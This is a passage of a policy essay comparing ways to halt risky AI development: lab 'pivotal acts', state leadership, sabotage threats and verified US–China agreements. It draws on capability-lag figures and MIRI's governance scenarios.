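The best public measurements put the United States and China in this position now. They compare closed models, which are available only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

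The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more for sabotage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160, between the scores of OpenAI's March and April models. The best closed models score 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

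These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The figures also do not measure military power. A country could be 93 days behind on a set of reasoning and coding tests and years behind, or ahead, in drones, satellites or submarine detection.

With a lead of only 93 days, a laboratory acting alone has almost no time. An engineer who criticized Yudkowsky expected to wait about that long just for components, so the act would have to rely on software or on inventions that need hardly any manufacturing.

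A state that wanted to use force would have the same problem, since Pimpale's counterforce plan needs two to five years of building. The state could use its lead to slow down and check its AI for dangers, but a rival that kept going would catch up in about three months.

Threats of sabotage look more practical, because the trailing country is close enough to do real damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A model can help a saboteur without being the world's best, although a guarded laboratory is a much harder target than an unpatched browser.

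When the race is close, governments also have a worse reason for sabotage, which is to take the lead. If China is three months behind and sabotage delays the leading American project by four months, China moves a month ahead. Even if Beijing only wanted to stop a dangerous experiment, Washington would have good reason to suspect it of trying to win. That suspicion is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the victim understanding what the saboteur wants it to stop doing.

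An agreement requires the smallest sacrifice at this stage, because neither country would be giving up a commanding lead. But the countries would have to be able to detect small violations, since a few months of secret progress could put the violator ahead.

Calendar time may understate the lead if AI speeds up research. At the tenfold speed in the *Superintelligence Strategy* example, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at the present rate. The leader's software could become far better than its rival's in about three months, but its factories and shipyards would still work at their usual speed.

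### A lead of several years

No country has a lead this long today. America's far larger stock of chips has produced a public lead of only months, so more chips alone might not create a longer one. Faster research or a breakthrough that the leader kept secret might create one.

A laboratory several years ahead of the rest of the world would have time to prepare a pivotal act, but it would struggle to stay independent because its own government and foreign intelligence agencies would notice its lead. If its government took control, the state would decide whether to carry out the act.

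State leadership is strongest when the leading state is far ahead in AI. That state could build new forces, put its data centres in protected sites, and spend a year or two on safety without losing first place. It could also offer China generous terms. But China would see its position worsen over the same period, and it would still have working nuclear weapons. Those weapons would also be the main reason to seek its consent, since it could no longer compete in AI.

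Threats of sabotage would be much less effective, since the leader would probably have better network defences. An agreement would appeal more to the country behind than to the country ahead. American leaders might still sign one if they feared losing control of their own AI, because being ahead would then only mean reaching that danger sooner.

### A lead that defeats nuclear forces

An actor with an overwhelming lead would no longer need a rival's consent to avoid retaliation. Of the three situations, this is the only one in which a laboratory's pivotal act could work roughly as defenders of such acts imagine. It is also the one in which nobody, including the host government, could hold the laboratory to its promises.

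Barnett and Scher describe a state-led route in which the United States stops all competing projects and perhaps forces other countries into an international regime that it leads. The regime might look like a verified agreement, with inspectors and limits on training, but the other members would be obeying it without having consented to it. It would last as long as the American advantage did. Mutual deterrence through sabotage would end, because the weaker side would have nothing left to threaten.

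Because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, the leader might also believe its lead was overwhelming when it was only large. Barnett and Scher ask whether the leader could use its advantage without violence, by demonstrating what its AI can do, guaranteeing a share of the benefits, or convincing others that a misaligned AI would endanger them too. These methods would also be less disastrous if the leader had overestimated its lead, because a failed demonstration would lose it some prestige, while a failed disarming strike could lead to nuclear retaliation against its cities.

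### What makes an act legitimate

A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* complained that the word "legitimate" blurs several claims together. If someone had invented a COVID test in 2020, one could object that it didn't work, that it had side effects, or that the regulator had not approved it. Calling the test "not legitimate" would suggest all of these without establishing any of them. Critch agreed, and changed his text to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". But consent is only part of what makes others accept an act, and the routes do better on some parts than on others:

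| Route | Legal authority | Consent of affected states | Domestic accountability | Trust that power will be given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory acting alone | None | None | Very weak | Weak |
| A state or coalition in the lead | Strong at home, weak abroad | Allies only | Partial | Weak among rivals |
| Threats of sabotage | Weak | Tacit at best | Weak | Fairly strong |
| A verified agreement | Strong among members | Strong among members, doubtful outside | Fairly strong in the United States, weak in China | Partial |

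Legal authority is hardest to get for action against a rival state, where it is most needed. The United Nations Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the United States and China could each veto approval for an attack on their own data centres. A laboratory that destroyed its competitors' hardware would be committing a crime in nearly every country where it did so. A government has wide powers at home. Barnett and Scher suggest that Washington might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence orders priority, to bring private companies into a national project, but that law has no force in China. States that sabotage one another usually rely on secrecy instead of a legal claim. A treaty gives members the clearest authority, but only over governments that have joined.

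An agreement would have the most consent from the affected states, but a deal between the United States and China would leave out many of them. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in other countries, nearly twice China's share, although American companies probably control much of it. Seven other countries have nuclear weapons. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would have vetoes, while other countries would live under limits the two had designed.

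India might object to the AI agreement as it has long objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed because it considers the division between recognised nuclear powers and everybody else discriminatory. The AI agreement would be fairer in one respect, since the two leading countries would also stop. But they would keep the best existing models and most of the chips, and a poorer country might reasonably ask why it should give up its chance to catch up. Taiwan, which could not sign the agreement, would lose sales of its most valuable product.

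A larger council or a share of the benefits would address some of this. Barnett and Scher contrast a national project, in which the United States would share benefits to placate other nations, with a halt, in which all countries would take part on more equal terms. Even so, outsiders would have more say under a US-China deal than under the alternatives, because a laboratory would not consult them, a coalition would consult only its allies, and two powers threatening each other's data centres might not consider them at all.

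A laboratory has weak domestic accountability, since it answers mainly to its board and owners. A national project answers to elected leaders but would keep most of its work secret, and Barnett and Scher ask how it could be publicly accountable, "if this is a goal". Intelligence agencies would plan any sabotage, and only a few legislators would know about it. An agreement would need the Senate's consent, and its limits would be public. Chinese citizens would have no comparable vote on any of the four routes.

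However, accountability can make an agreement less durable. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, after a change of president. Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to survive such changes better than that deal did. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon, but voters could still elect a government that wants to resume the race.

Whoever stops AI development will have the most difficulty showing that they will later give up the power to do so. Yudkowsky doubted that the enforcers in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* would stay friendly to the people they policed, and the same doubt applies to his own example of a team that burns the world's AI chips. The team could then delete its AI, which would be convincing proof that it did not want to rule, but the ban would lapse as soon as somebody built new chips. If the team kept its AI to enforce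 the ban, everyone else would have to trust it indefinitely.

A state that used force to keep its rivals from building AI would face the same choice. Threats of sabotage largely avoid that choice, since no country gains a monopoly to surrender. An agreement divides the power, so neither Washington nor Beijing could turn the inspectors on the rest of the world without the other's approval. Other countries might not be very reassured, because Washington and Beijing could still agree to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

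### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, writing for MIRI's Technical Governance Team rather than MIRI as a whole, use a different set of four scenarios. "Off Switch and Halt" is close to the verified agreement, and "Threat of Sabotage" is modelled on MAIM. "US National Project" is the more aggressive version of state leadership, in which Washington races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies lead and the government interferes little.

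Barnett and Scher have no separate scenario for a laboratory's pivotal act. They include it as one possible ending of Light-Touch, with a single actor gaining a decisive advantage and imposing its own control over AI development. This seems sensible, because a laboratory could only attempt the act if the government had left it alone until then. Light-Touch itself matches none of the four routes, since it is a starting point with no plan for stopping anyone. Barnett and Scher don't believe it can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI affects national security.

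Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium under Light-Touch, and high under both a national project and threats of sabotage. The comparison of routes supports the high rating for a national project that aims to dominate. It gives less support to that rating for a coalition that uses its lead to bargain, and still less for a joint project with China as a full member. Their national project scenario covers neither of these. There is little disagreement about the high rating for sabotage. Barnett and Scher think the sabotage regime could become more stable if countries lengthened their breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They acknowledge that the regime would then look much like an off switch.

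The largest difference concerns the halt. Barnett and Scher base their ratings mainly on each scenario's general description, and they list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback. Someone choosing a policy also has to consider what happens if the attempt fails. Let h be the chance of achieving a halt, w the risk of war under it, and u the risk if the world goes on racing. An attempt then carries a risk of

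hw + (1 − h)u.

With invented figures of 2 per cent for w, 20 per cent for u and a one in four chance of success, the risk is 15.5 per cent. That is lower than the risk from racing but still high, and most of it comes from the chance that no halt happens. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the race no worse than before. Barnett and Scher give some reason to accept this, since they think better security and information about foreign AI would be useful with or without a halt.

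With their off switch, governments would first build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI and decide later whether to use them, an option that is easy to overlook when choosing among the four routes. The commenter who proposed the trade-off made a similar point about COVID-19, arguing that a shock can change political leaders' priorities without making them wiser, and that someone who already had vaccine factories and trial designs ready would have got approval much faster. An off switch would need less consent at the outset than a halt, because a government could support it without believing that superintelligence was near. But Washington and Beijing would still both have to agree to use it, and by then one of them might be years ahead.
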